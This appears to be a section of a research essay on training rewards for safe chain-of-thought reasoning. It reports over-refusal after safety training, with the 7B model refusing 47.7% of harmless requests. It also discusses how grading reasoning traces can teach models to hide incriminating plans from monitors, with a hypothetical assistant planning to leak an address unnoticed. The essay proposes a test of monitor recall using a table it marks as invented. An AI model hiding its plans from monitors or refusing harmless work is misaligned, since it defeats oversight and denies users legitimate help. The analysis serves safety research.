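The non-maliciousness reward matters most. The paper describes it as covering both the reasoning trace and the answer, but the published prompt instructs GPT-4o to judge only the answer. Rewards for reasoning therefore seem to work as an addition to a strong reward for the answer, not as a replacement for it.

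They can also make a model too cautious. The 7B model refused 4.7% of harmless requests before training and 47.7% afterwards. Adding harmless requests to the training data, with rewards for answering them, brought this down to 22.3%. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by making half of their training prompts harmless and penalising refusals on them. Their 8B model answered 91.2% of the difficult but harmless requests in one test, up from 67.6%.

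### The case against grading the trace

A reward for safe reasoning can change the text of a trace without changing what the model does. Suppose the parcel company's assistant from the earlier example writes, "If I log it as a delivery query, nobody will notice," and then discloses the address. If only the sentence lowers the reward, the assistant can avoid the penalty by dropping the plan or by no longer writing it down. Both changes get the same reward, but the second leaves less evidence of the plan for a monitor reading the trace.

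OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* gives this as the reason for the company's policy against directly grading the chain of thought (CoT), or reasoning trace, in reinforcement learning. The post calls such grading "one of the clearest risks to monitorability", meaning the ability to detect misbehaviour by reading traces. OpenAI says it had earlier shown that a model can learn to omit incriminating thoughts while it continues to misbehave.

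Zhou and colleagues cite Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) on traces that become obfuscated under optimisation pressure, and Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) on models that learn to hide information in their traces when training supervises the reasoning process. Keeping graders away from the trace may not prevent this. Kakkar and colleagues cite Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), who argue that supervising only the output can also obfuscate the trace.

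OpenAI also has some evidence that the damage doesn't always occur. An automated check found that graders had accidentally scored traces in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an outside group, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

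This result is reassuring about those runs, but it is weaker evidence about a reward designed to act on the trace. Up to half of the total reward used by Zhou and colleagues depends on the trace. OpenAI still expects monitorability to decline under enough pressure and has kept its policy.

A second reply is that the reward can also check the answer. A model that hid its intentions and then gave harmful instructions would lose the answer half of the reward in the formula above. This works for chatbots because a guard can detect the harmful text. It works much less well for an agent whose damage is hard to see in its output, since the trace may be the only evidence of what went wrong.

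Zhou and colleagues also tested whether their model had only learned to satisfy the judge used in training. They used two other models, neither involved in training, to identify safety-aware sentences. Under attack, these judges found that the full reward led the answer-only reward by 15.3 and 18.2 points, close to the original judge's 17.3. On ordinary prompts, one new judge put the full reward 3 points ahead and the other put it 2.8 points behind. The results under attack are good evidence that the text really changed, but they don't show that the sentences reflect what drives the model's behaviour, because all three judges read the same text.

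The choice depends largely on what the trace is for. If users can read it, as with open-weight models, a harmful plan in the trace can itself cause harm, and there is a reasonable case for training it away. If the developer keeps the trace private and relies on it to catch misbehaviour, OpenAI's policy seems the better default. A step scorer can still serve as a monitor there, as long as its verdicts aren't used in the reward.

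### Testing the scorer before and after training

A static benchmark can't show whether a scorer will stay reliable when a model is optimised against it, because the benchmark's traces existed before any model trained against that scorer. A high benchmark score shows that the scorer handles the mistakes in those traces, but not what a model will write after thousands of attempts to increase its reward.

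A direct test would measure the scorer against fresh human labels before and after training:

1. Researchers fix the scorer and sample traces from the untrained model. People label the steps without seeing the scores, including many steps that the scorer passes.
2. They train the model on the scorer and save copies at several points.
3. Each copy writes new traces for the same prompts. People label these under the same guideline, without knowing which copy wrote them.
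4. The researchers repeat the process with a model trained only on its answers. Changes that appear in both models probably don't come from the step reward.

The invented results below are for 1,000 steps from each stage.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that people call unsafe | 300 | 100 |
| Unsafe steps flagged | 240 | 20 |
| Unsafe steps passed | 60 | 80 |
| Safe steps flagged | 35 | 18 |
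| Accuracy | 90.5% | 90.2% |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |

The scorer's accuracy hardly changes after training, but it now misses four in five unsafe steps. Training did make the model safer, reducing the number of unsafe steps by 67%, but the scorer's flags overstate the improvement because they fell by 86%, from 275 to 38.

Recall can fall even if the model hasn't learned to fool the scorer. If training had removed only the steps that the scorer flagged, the 60 unsafe steps it missed would remain and recall would be zero. The rise in missed steps from 60 to 80 is stronger evidence, because it means the model is writing more unsafe steps that the scorer accepts. Detecting a rise of this size reliably would take about 2,500 labelled steps at each stage, even if the steps were independent.

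Human labellers can't spot a plan that the model no longer writes down. To cover such cases, the researchers would also need tasks where they can confirm misbehaviour without the trace, for instance by checking whether data left a sealed environment. They could then measure whether a monitor reading the trace still catches misbehaviour as often as before.

*SAVeR²* includes part of such a test, for outputs instead of steps. Llama Guard agreed with human labels on 89.3% of outputs from the base model, with a kappa of 0.79, and on 99.0% after training. People judged every output in the second sample safe, so the sample gives no sign that the model had learned to get harmful outputs past Llama Guard. But the 99.0% agreement doesn't show whether Llama Guard would still catch an unsafe output, because the sample contained none. The training reward also came from GPT-4o, not Llama Guard. A separate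 check found kappas of 0.78 to 0.87 between GPT-4o's grades and human scores, but it didn't compare responses from before and after training.

Zhou and colleagues checked their judge against people on 100 outputs, apparently all from a model before training. The judge matched the majority of three people on 93 of them, which gives a kappa of about 0.86, a good result for a static test. The training that followed was short, at about 63 updates, compared with up to 160 for the smaller *SAVeR²* models and 500 for the largest. Even repeating the check on the trained models would therefore be weak evidence of how well the judge would work in a much longer run.
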